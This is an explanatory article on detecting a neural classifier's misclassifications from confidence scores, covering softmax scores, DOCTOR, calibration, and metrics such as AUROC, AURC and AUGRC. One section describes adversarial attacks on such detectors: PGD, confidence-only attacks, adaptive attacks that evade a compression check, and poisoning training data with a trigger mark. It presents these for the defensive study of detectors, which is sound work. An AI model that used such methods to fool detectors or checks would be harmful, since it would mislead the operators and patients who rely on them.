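# Detecting misclassifications from a neural network's confidence, and how such detectors can be manipulated

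## Classifiers, confidence scores and the decision to accept or reject

A misclassification detector is a rule that scores each of a classifier's predictions and flags those likely to be wrong. The classifier might be a neural network that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or a model that approves loans. Its operator can accept the confident predictions and send the flagged ones to a person. In 1957, before deep learning, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads characters should decline to read one. For neural networks, the usual starting point is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed the network's highest class probability as the baseline score for comparing other detectors.

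Most of these detectors use a confidence score that the network already computes. They therefore need little extra computation, but anyone who can change the score can influence which misclassifications the system accepts.

### From an input to a probability

An image classifier first turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. ViT-B/16, an image model common in this research, has 768 of them. A final layer then computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus an offset. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write this as z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) are the features of input x, and W and b are the weights and offsets that the network learned in training. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

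Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat". Its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class, is 0.67, and its logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is 1. Both are confidence scores, numbers that rank predictions from least to most trustworthy. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, allow a confidence score to be any real number, since only the order matters.

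Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the MSP from 0.67 to 0.87. The probabilities always add up to one over the network's classes, so a network trained only on cats, dogs and foxes must divide all the probability among those three even when the photograph shows a truck. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average MSP of 91%. On real digits, the wrong predictions had an average MSP of 86%. These values are far too high to be read as the probability that a prediction is correct, but wrong predictions still tended to score lower than right ones, and a detector needs only that tendency.

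### The rule and its costs

Selective classification means predicting only when the confidence score reaches a threshold and abstaining otherwise. The system would accept the "cat" prediction above at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.8 it would abstain and leave the picture to a person. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, the share of inputs that the system accepts. If correct predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones, raising the threshold also lowers the selective risk, the error rate among the accepted inputs.

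*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a radiology triage tool that must decide, for each image, whether to act on its output or pass the case to a radiologist. In a wrong acceptance, the tool might label a tumour "healthy" with high confidence, so that no radiologist looks at the scan in time. In a wrong rejection, a radiologist has to check a scan that the tool labelled correctly. Each check takes only a few minutes, but with enough of them the tool saves no work.

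Chow's rule sets the threshold for accepting a prediction from the losses assigned to errors and referrals. If a correct prediction has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1, accepting a prediction that has probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p. Referring it has a loss of c, so the rule accepts when p is at least 1 − c. If the loss from a referral is a tenth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 0.9.

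Medical classifiers rarely make just one kind of error. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses a cost table in which a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 10 and a referral to a radiologist 0.2. If the tool labels a scan "diseased" with probability 0.95, acting on that label has an expected cost of 0.05, which is less than the cost of a referral, so the tool should act on it. If it labels a scan "healthy" with the same probability, the expected cost is 0.5, so the scan should go to the radiologist. The thresholds are 0.80 for "diseased" and 0.98 for "healthy", so a single cut-off on the MSP would be wrong for at least one of them.

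### Four different questions

People ask at least four things of a confidence score, and the literature often runs them together. For the X-ray classifier they are:

- **Is this prediction wrong?** This is misclassification detection. The answer depends on the classifier as well as the image, because one network may get right what another gets wrong.
- **Is this input unlike the training data?** Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. An X-ray of a foot would be a clear case.
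- **Has someone tampered with this input?** This is adversarial detection.
- **Is the stated probability accurate?** This is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. It is a property of many predictions taken together, and nobody can check it on a single scan.

Whether an input is unusual, whether the classifier mislabels it and whether someone has tampered with it are separate questions. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is unusual, but the classifier may well label it correctly. The classifier may also mislabel an ordinary ape, and the standard test for out-of-distribution detectors counts accepting that image as correct. An attacker can also alter an image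 without changing the correct label the classifier gives it.

Experiments also support separating the detection of unfamiliar inputs from the detection of misclassifications. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, once with standard training and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but its maximum softmax probability (MSP) was worse at ranking its own mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore propose two scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the predicted label can be trusted. The extra score helped noticeably when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally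 when they were similar to it.

### Calibrated is not the same as useful

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define perfect calibration as follows: for every value t, among the predictions with confidence t, a fraction t is correct. Neither this property nor a good ranking guarantees the other. Take ten predictions, eight right and two wrong, and two ways of scoring them:

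| | Score on the eight correct | Score on the two wrong | Calibrated? | Can a threshold remove the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes, 80% are right | No, all ten are tied |
| Score B | 0.55 | 0.51 | No, at 0.55 all are right and at 0.51 none | Yes, at 0.53 |

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists Score A, which always gives the model's overall accuracy, as one way to cheat at calibration. Score B looks cautious and is badly calibrated, but it separates correct predictions from errors perfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes correct ranking as a weaker requirement than calibration. If a score ranks predictions by their true chance of being right, some increasing function will convert it into calibrated probabilities. No function can make Score A rank predictions, because any function of a constant is also constant.

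Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, treats calibration as often necessary for setting a threshold. Jaeger and colleagues argue that it is not, because one can use a labelled validation set to find the cut-off that rejects 20% of cases or leaves at most 5% errors, without interpreting the confidence score itself. They seem to have different procedures in mind. Chow's formula relies on the score being a correct probability. A cut-off chosen from labelled data does not, but it does require future data to resemble the validation set. When Jaeger and colleagues tested such cut-offs on CIFAR-100, the target error rate held on ordinary test images but began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily.

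The most common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. With a constant of 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the MSP drops from 0.67 to 0.51. With three or more classes, this can change how a few predictions rank by confidence, but the effect is small. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on three networks trained on CIFAR-100. Calibration improved consistently, but the distance from a perfect ranking stayed largely the same.

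### Why one forward pass is attractive

The MSP and the logit margin come from the single run of the network, or forward pass, that produces the prediction. They are also post-hoc, meaning anyone with access to a trained classifier's outputs can compute them without retraining it.

The better-known alternatives require more computation. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, typically five, that differ only in their random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities and takes the highest average as its confidence, which is lower when the networks disagree. Five networks require five training runs and five forward passes per input. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, but it must have dropout layers, which switch off a random share of the units. Dropout normally runs only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on afterwards and averages the outputs of many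 passes over the same input, each with different units switched off. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 passes per image.

In the comparison by Rabanser and Papernot, five-network ensembles improved the ordering of predictions more than any other method tested, because averaging reorders predictions while temperature scaling mostly rescales them. The case for Monte Carlo dropout as an error detector is weaker. Jaeger and colleagues included it in their benchmark, and the plain MSP performed best overall. Running five networks may take too much computation for a camera on a fast production line, so scores that need little computation are worth understanding even where an ensemble would do somewhat better.

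### Inputs that an attacker has chosen

The discussion so far assumes that errors are accidental, but people can also cause them deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to alter the network's output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes a person can barely see can make an image classifier switch its answer.

The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an image. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of these numbers by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Kalita and Singh report results at 2/255, which would keep the same value between 118 and 122.

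Random changes of this size seldom do much. An attacker instead uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel value so that the network's error grows fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Kalita and Singh describe as the standard attack of this type, works in a loop:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the harmful direction.
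3. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat from the new image.

An attacker can target the confidence score itself instead of trying to increase the classification error. Galil and El-Yaniv built an attack that changes the network's confidence but leaves its predicted class the same. Such a label-preserving confidence attack can work with very small changes to the image, because it does not have to move the image into another class.

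What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, and in the strict version that Galil and El-Yaniv studied, only the predicted labels. They instead computed gradients on an ensemble of other networks and relied on the resulting changes to the input also working on the target.

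A third distinction is whether the attacker knows how the detector works. For example, a detector might compress each image as a JPEG and raise an alarm if the prediction changes. An attacker who doesn't know about this check will often trigger it. An adaptive attack includes the check in its objective and searches for an image that is misclassified both before and after compression. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, but the attacker can use a smooth approximation instead. Kalita and Singh note that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows how they work, so a good result against plain PGD is weak evidence of security.

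### Who might want to manipulate a detector

The most obvious attacker is someone who supplies inputs to the model. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay, and an attacker who wants it to fund as many defaulters as possible. A conventional attack would lower the model's accuracy, which the lender might notice. An attack on confidence alone moves bad applications to the top of the list without changing accuracy. The same method can also push the confidence of correct predictions below the threshold, so that human reviewers get more cases than they can handle.

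Someone who supplies training data can manipulate the detector without altering the input at decision time. Training examples with a chosen mark and a false label could teach the network to make confident errors whenever the mark appears, and a detector that relies on this confidence would accept them. Tampering with the validation data could also shift the threshold for accepting predictions.

The model's owner has the most control and may want correct predictions rejected, whereas outsiders usually want wrong ones accepted. Rabanser shows that an owner can train a model to report artificially low confidence for a chosen group of people while keeping its overall accuracy high. A lender could then turn those applicants away, or leave them waiting for a review, and give the model's low confidence as the reason.

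## How a misclassification detector is measured

To compare two detectors, or to tell how far an attack has weakened one, researchers measure how well a confidence score separates right predictions from wrong ones. They use several metrics, which can rank the same detectors differently. Each can be computed by hand on a small example. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions on a labelled test set and, from most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

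### Measures of ranking

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct predictions and two wrong ones make six pairs, and the correct prediction scores higher in five of them. In the sixth pair, the third prediction, which is wrong, scores higher than the fourth, which is correct. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

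The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. A common measure at a single threshold is the false rejection rate when the detector catches 95% of errors, which is the share of correct predictions it rejects at that threshold. With only two errors, catching 95% means catching both, so the system has to reject the third, fourth and fifth predictions. This rejects one of the three correct predictions, so the false rejection rate is 33%.

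This false rejection rate can be high even when the AUROC looks excellent. In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) tested the MSP of a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The AUROC was 93.8%, but catching 95% of the errors meant rejecting 18.2% of the correct predictions. In 10,000 photographs, the detector would catch 475 errors and reject about 1,730 correct predictions. On photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was only slightly lower, at 92.3%, but the false rejection rate was 38.6%.

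### Measures of the errors that get through

A risk-coverage curve shows what happens as the operator lowers the threshold and accepts more predictions. It plots the selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, against the coverage. For the five predictions, the curve has five points:

| Accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ranking | Joint risk |
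|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.197** | **0.13** | **0.16** |

The area under this curve (AURC) is the mean selective risk, which is 0.197 here. Even a perfect ranking, with both errors at the bottom, would have an AURC of 0.13, because the operator must accept the errors to reach full coverage. Subtracting this unavoidable part gives the excess AURC, 0.067.

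The joint risk in the last column is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all predictions, five, instead of only the accepted ones. It estimates the probability that a prediction is both accepted and wrong. AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is the mean joint risk, which is 0.16 here.

AURC figures from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers compute the area in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the curve, which starts at the first accepted prediction. For the five predictions, this gives 0.196, or 0.157 without the division. Many papers also report AURC multiplied by 1,000.

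### Comparing two classifiers

Model X is the classifier in the example, and Model Y is a hypothetical second classifier that makes only one error on the same five inputs. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, rescales AURC so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The table includes this relative AURC.

| | Model X | Model Y |
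|---|---|---|
| Predictions, most confident first | right, right, wrong, right, wrong | right, right, right, wrong, right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.197 | 0.09 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| Relative AURC (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Model X has the higher AUROC, but Model Y is safer to use. Model Y lets through no more errors than Model X for any number of accepted predictions, and fewer when the operator accepts three or five. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it only compares a model's errors with the same model's correct predictions. Extra mistakes can even raise a model's AUROC if they have low confidence. If Model X made a sixth prediction that was wrong and had the lowest confidence, its AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.89.

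AURC, by contrast, depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a lower AURC does not necessarily mean that a model ranks its predictions better. Model Y ranks its predictions worse than Model X by AUROC, but its higher accuracy gives it an AURC of 0.09, below the 0.13 that Model X would reach with a perfect ranking. Excess AURC subtracts the lowest AURC possible at each model's accuracy, but this does not fully remove the effect of accuracy, and Model Y still scores better.

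Shin and Kim use excess AURC as their main measure and describe it as comparable across networks with different accuracies. The example is a reason to be cautious about that claim, but their main comparison doesn't depend on it. They compare two scores on the same network, so the accuracy is the same and the subtracted part cancels out.

### The case for one common test

Confusion between accuracy and ranking has affected published results. ConfidNet, a 2019 method, trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. Its developers reported that it detected errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than Monte Carlo dropout. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced its advantage in AUROC but also found that dropout made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had the lower AURC on both datasets, 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100, so it was the better choice for reducing errors among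 accepted predictions.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake persists because four research fields work on the same problem with different tests. Misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation all aim to stop a classifier from failing unnoticed, but researchers rarely compare methods from different fields. Jaeger and colleagues propose a common test, which must cover many causes of failure, check whether the detector finds the classifier's actual errors, and use a single score that includes any effect of the method on the classifier's accuracy. They recommend AURC as the score.

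They then ran this test on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. Besides ordinary test images, they used blurred and otherwise corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. None of the published alternatives beat the softmax baselines, with or without dropout, across this range. Methods designed for out-of-distribution detection did best on images very unlike the training data, but lost that advantage when the changes were subtler.

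The study also found that rounding can make the MSP look worse than it is. A very confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, which leaves those predictions tied. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the MSP was 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. A new score could therefore appear to beat the MSP by nine points only because it avoids the rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling before the softmax.

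### The objection to AURC

Some of the same researchers later concluded that AURC was the wrong score. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that it gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. An error raises the selective risk at the coverage where the system first accepts it and at every higher coverage. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls gradually as coverage increases.

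In a test with 1,000 predictions ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place, but only twice as much to AUGRC. Moving the error from first to tenth place reduces its contribution to AURC by 38% and to AUGRC by less than 1%.

Selective risk is the chance that an accepted label is wrong, so it is the right measure for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted. Traub and colleagues object only to averaging it over all thresholds, because each threshold accepts a different group of patients. The joint risk always refers to everyone whose scan enters the system.

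AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy, a, and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

The last term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, and the rest is what ranking errors add. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC, but it does not always lower AURC. For Model X, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 rather than the table's 0.16, because the formula measures the area under straight lines between the points, while the table averages the heights at the end of each step. With 10,000 predictions, the difference would be negligible.

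In one comparison on CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers, which learns a confidence score, had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. Four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its selective risk. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly penalise detectors for mistakes in the test labels.

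This is a good argument against using AURC to choose between detectors that perform similarly. Someone who worries most about confident errors might still want to give them extra weight, but it would be better to choose that weight deliberately than to use the one AURC implies.

### What later studies found

Traub and colleagues reran the earlier benchmark with 13 confidence scores and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. No score consistently beat the MSP under AUGRC either, although Monte Carlo dropout did so in most settings. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) compared a selective classifier with a version that also retrieves similar examples from a dataset, and both measures led to the same conclusion.

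Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, is a stronger challenge to the earlier finding. By excess AURC, it matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test data, and the three losses were within the variation between runs. CANARY supplements the MSP with information from the network's features, so this result is compatible with the failure of earlier rivals that tried to do without the MSP. It does show, however, that the plain MSP can be improved across a wide range of shifts.

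### Probabilities, costs and unfamiliar inputs

AUROC, AURC and AUGRC depend only on the order of the scores and on which predictions are wrong, so they don't detect a loss of calibration that leaves both unchanged. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) measured how a model that finds shadows in overhead images deteriorated in new places. The gap in ordinary AURC was 0.136 on shadow pixels, but it was 0.315 when the measure used the probabilities themselves instead of a count of errors. An operator who reads the scores as probabilities therefore needs a separate check, such as the expected calibration error, which averages the difference between confidence and accuracy.

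The usual versions of these measures also treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose one of Model X's two errors is a missed tumour and the other is a false alarm. AURC is the same whichever error is more confident, but an operator who accepts the three most confident predictions will miss the tumour only if that error is the more confident one. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC can rank the less useful system higher when some errors are worse than others. The remedy is to average the severity of accepted errors instead of counting them. The definition of selective risk in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) allows this, and so does AUGRC.

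Li and colleagues, who use separate scores for familiarity and correctness, extend AURC to test sets that contain both ordinary and out-of-distribution images. Their version uses the best available pair of thresholds at each coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. The result is therefore an optimistic bound, and a system that has to fix its thresholds before seeing the test data may gain less from the second score, or nothing.

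### The distance from an ideal detector

A disappointing result can come from the confidence score, the data, or the classifier. To separate these causes, Rabanser and Papernot start from the selective-classification gap, which is the difference, at a given coverage, between the accuracy of an ideal ranking and the system's accuracy.

An ideal ranking accepts all the correct predictions first. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the ideal accuracy is 1 up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. Model X has an overall accuracy of 60%, so at 60% coverage an ideal ranking would accept only correct predictions. Only two of the three predictions Model X accepts at that point are correct, so its accuracy is 0.333 below the ideal. At the other four points the gap is zero. The average gap over the five points is 0.067, the same as the excess AURC.

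Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

- Noise in the labels. If radiologists would split evenly over a scan, no score can predict which label the test set will contain.
- Limits of the classifier, which may be too simple to learn the best decision rule.
- Ranking errors, where the score places a prediction with a lower chance of being right above one with a higher chance.
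- Chance variation in a finite test set. Four times as much data halves this term.
- Practical problems, chiefly incomplete training and data that differ from the training data.

In their experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal, and the gap was larger for images on which human labellers disagreed. A better threshold could not fix either problem. One test for ranking errors is to train a second model to predict when the classifier will be wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score is missing available information.

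The five terms are useful for deciding what to try next, but they don't divide the gap into exact shares, because their sum is only an upper limit on it. One change can also affect several terms. A larger network, for example, may be both more accurate and better at ranking its predictions.

### Setting the threshold

None of these measures gives the operator a threshold. The simple approach is to choose one that keeps the error rate on validation data below a target, such as 5%. But the observed rate depends partly on chance, and if the operator searches many thresholds for the best result, the chosen threshold's observed error rate is likely to be lower than its true rate.

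Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses an established statistical method to allow for this:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the validation labels.
2. For each candidate, count the accepted images and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
3. Make each bound stricter to allow for the number of rules under test. The study had 315 combinations of score, threshold and validation-set size, so each bound could fail with a probability of only 0.05/315, or about 0.00016.
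4. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most images. If there is none, don't certify any.

With a classifier that was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 validation images, the best threshold for a 5% target error rate accepted 84.8% of the test images. The threshold was applied to entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. Only 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong. The error rate was far below the target because the bound is conservative, which also means that people must check more images than the target requires.

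Thresholds are much harder to certify with a small validation set. At this level of strictness, a threshold must accept at least 171 validation images without a single error before the bound falls below 5%. That is over two thirds of a 250-image set, so a score that ranks poorly is unlikely to meet the requirement. At that size, no threshold could be certified for a score based on distances between features, or for a combination of that distance with the MSP and entropy. The minimum of 171 follows from the arithmetic, but the study's exact percentages come from one dataset and one trained network and may not carry over to other systems.

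The guarantee holds with 95% probability if the validation images and the future images are independent draws from the same population. It does not apply to any particular image. It also fails if an attacker chooses the inputs, so a detector with a certified threshold still needs to be tested with adaptive attacks.

### When the data shift

Suppose a hospital's threshold accepts 800 of every 1,000 scans, and 16 of those are misclassified. The hospital then installs a new scanner that produces slightly different images. If the classifier becomes less confident, the system accepts fewer scans and sends more to the radiologists. If the classifier stays just as confident but makes more mistakes, the system might still accept 800 scans but misclassify 80 of them, raising the error rate among accepted scans from 2% to 10%.

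A shift can also damage the ranking, and then moving the threshold may not restore the old balance between coverage and errors. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap from the ideal curve widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, and when a cancer classifier received tissue images from a different hospital. When Jaeger and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the thresholds they set with a stricter statistical guarantee met the 15% error target for longer as the corruption increased, but a margin for chance variation is not designed to cover a change in the data.

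Good results on familiar data can lead an operator to choose the wrong detector. In the tissue-image tests by Jaeger and colleagues, a vision transformer with Monte Carlo dropout had a slightly lower AURC on familiar data than one with the plain MSP, 0.00005 against 0.00009. On images from a new hospital, the dropout version's AURC was 0.304, against 0.063 for the MSP. The operator would need labelled scans from the new hospital to discover this. Without labels, the operator could see whether the system was accepting more or fewer scans than before, but not how many of the accepted scans it had misclassified.

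## Scores computed from the output probabilities

The simplest confidence scores use only the logits, or the probabilities softmax computes from them. The table shows the common ones for the earlier cat, dog and fox example, where the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Here p is a class's probability, z is its logit and Σ is a sum over the classes.

| Score | Formula | Value for 2, 1, 0 | More confident when | Value after adding 100 to every logit |
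|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest p | 0.67 | high | 0.67 |
| Probability gap | largest p − second-largest p | 0.42 | high | 0.42 |
| Logit margin | largest z − second-largest z | 1 | high | 1 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p | 0.83 | low | 0.83 |
| DOCTOR | 1 − Σ p² | 0.49 | low | 0.49 |
| Maximum logit | largest z | 2 | high | 102 |
| Energy | −log Σ eᶻ | −2.41 | low | −102.41 |

### Why the MSP works at all

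If the softmax probabilities were the true chances of each class, 1 − MSP would be exactly the chance of an error, and no other score could rank predictions better. Real networks' probabilities are not this accurate, but training with the usual loss pushes them closer to the true chances. Cattelan and Silva (2023) therefore argue in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that simple corrections can add little when a network has been designed and trained to estimate these probabilities well.

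In the 2016 tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel, the MSP's AUROC was 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. It fell as the task got harder and the classifiers' error rate rose, from 1.7% on the digits to 5% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on CIFAR-100. On text, the MSP's AUROC was 82% for a simple classifier of film reviews and 96% for a network that labelled the parts of speech in newspaper articles.

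These scores also help detect errors because many misclassified inputs lie close to a boundary between classes. For any two classes, the logit margin is proportional to the distance between an input's features and the boundary where the prediction would switch from one class to the other. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) shows that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and entropy likewise flag inputs close to a boundary. A misclassified input far inside the wrong class's region gets a high MSP, so any MSP threshold that catches it also rejects many correct predictions.

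The maximum logit and energy are less suited to finding errors. Researchers use both mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs, which they expect to produce low logits for every class. The logarithm of the MSP is the maximum logit minus log Σ eᶻ, so each score keeps only one of these two terms and loses the comparison between them. For example, an input with logits 10, 10 and 0 is split evenly between two classes and has an MSP of 0.5, while an input with logits 5, 0 and 0 has an MSP of 0.99. The maximum logit and energy both rank the first input as more trustworthy. In tests by Granese and colleagues on CIFAR-100, energy had an AUROC of 78.7%, against 86.9% for the MSP.

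### Where the scores disagree

The other scores in the table usually rank predictions in much the same order as the MSP. They differ in how they treat the classes that the network did not choose. Two predictions with the same MSP make this visible:

| Score | Probabilities 0.6, 0.4, 0 | Probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Ranked as more trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.6 | 0.6 | tie |
| Probability gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | second |
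| Logit margin | 0.41 | 1.10 | second |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.95 | first |
| DOCTOR | 0.48 | 0.56 | first |

The two gap scores penalise a single strong rival class, while entropy and DOCTOR penalise probability spread over many classes. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) ignores this difference, so two predictions with a top probability of 60% get the same score. If the probabilities are accurate, this tie is correct, because both predictions have a 40% chance of being wrong. Another score can therefore beat the MSP only if the network's probabilities are wrong in a systematic way that the score corrects.

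### How DOCTOR is derived

Granese and colleagues proposed DOCTOR in 2021 as a way to use all the probabilities instead of only the largest. Their derivation starts from a test that nobody can run:

1. Suppose someone knew how often each input occurs among the classifier's errors and among its correct predictions. The best possible test rejects an input if it is more than γ times as common among the errors. Setting γ to 1 minimises the sum of two rates, the share of correct predictions rejected and the share of errors accepted.
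2. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as rejecting an input when its probability of error, Pe(x), exceeds a threshold. With γ = 1, the threshold equals the classifier's overall error rate. A classifier with 95% accuracy would reject every prediction that had more than a 5% chance of being wrong.
3. Nobody knows Pe(x). It depends on the true probability of the predicted class, and a dataset normally has only one label for each input.
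4. DOCTOR substitutes a quantity that the softmax does provide. Imagine drawing two labels at random from the network's own probabilities. They differ with probability 1 − g(x), where g(x) = Σ p². DOCTOR rejects the input when (1 − g) / g exceeds the threshold.

The justification for the last step is a pair of bounds:

1 − √g(x) − Δ(x) ≤ Pe(x) ≤ 1 − g(x) + Δ(x)

Here Δ = 2√(2 KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. If the network's probabilities were exact, Δ would be zero, and the probability of error for the cat prediction, where g is 0.51, would be between 0.29 and 0.49.

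These bounds are not a reason to prefer DOCTOR to the MSP. The proof first shows that 1 − MSP is within Δ of the true probability of error, then widens the interval to include g. For the cat, 1 − MSP is 0.33, which would be the exact probability of error if Δ were zero. The bounds also quickly become useless as Δ grows. If a two-class network gives its prediction a probability of 95% when the true probability is 80%, Δ is already above 1, and the bounds allow any probability of error from 0 to 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether DOCTOR ranks predictions better than the MSP.

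### The results of 2021

On CIFAR-10, DOCTOR had an AUROC of 94.0%, compared with 93.8% for the MSP. When set to catch 95% of the errors, DOCTOR rejected 17.9% of the correct predictions and the MSP rejected 18.2%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 87.0% for DOCTOR and 86.9% for the MSP, and on the house-number photographs they were equal.

Pre-processing the input gave a larger gain. It computes the gradient of DOCTOR's score and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the estimated probability of error. The detector then scores the shifted image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC to 95.2% and cut false rejections from 17.9% to 13.9%. In the earlier example of 10,000 photographs, the system would reject about 1,320 correct predictions instead of the MSP's 1,730.

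Pre-processing needs the network's gradients and at least one extra pass, so it loses some of the simplicity of using only the output probabilities. The reported gain may also be somewhat too high, because Granese and colleagues had no separate validation data. They tried many combinations of step size and temperature and reported settings that did well on average across their test sets.

### With two classes, the ranking cannot change

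DOCTOR also appeared to beat the MSP on IMDb, a set of film reviews that a classifier labels as positive or negative. Its AUROC was 84.4%, compared with 83.7% for the MSP. To catch 95% of errors, DOCTOR rejected 54.2% of correct predictions and the MSP rejected 61.7%, but the scores themselves cannot have caused these differences.

With two classes, if the larger probability is p, the other is 1 − p. The sum of squares is then p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p), which increases as p goes from 0.5 to 1. Any prediction with a higher MSP therefore also has a better DOCTOR score, so the two scores rank the reviews in the same order and have the same AUROC.

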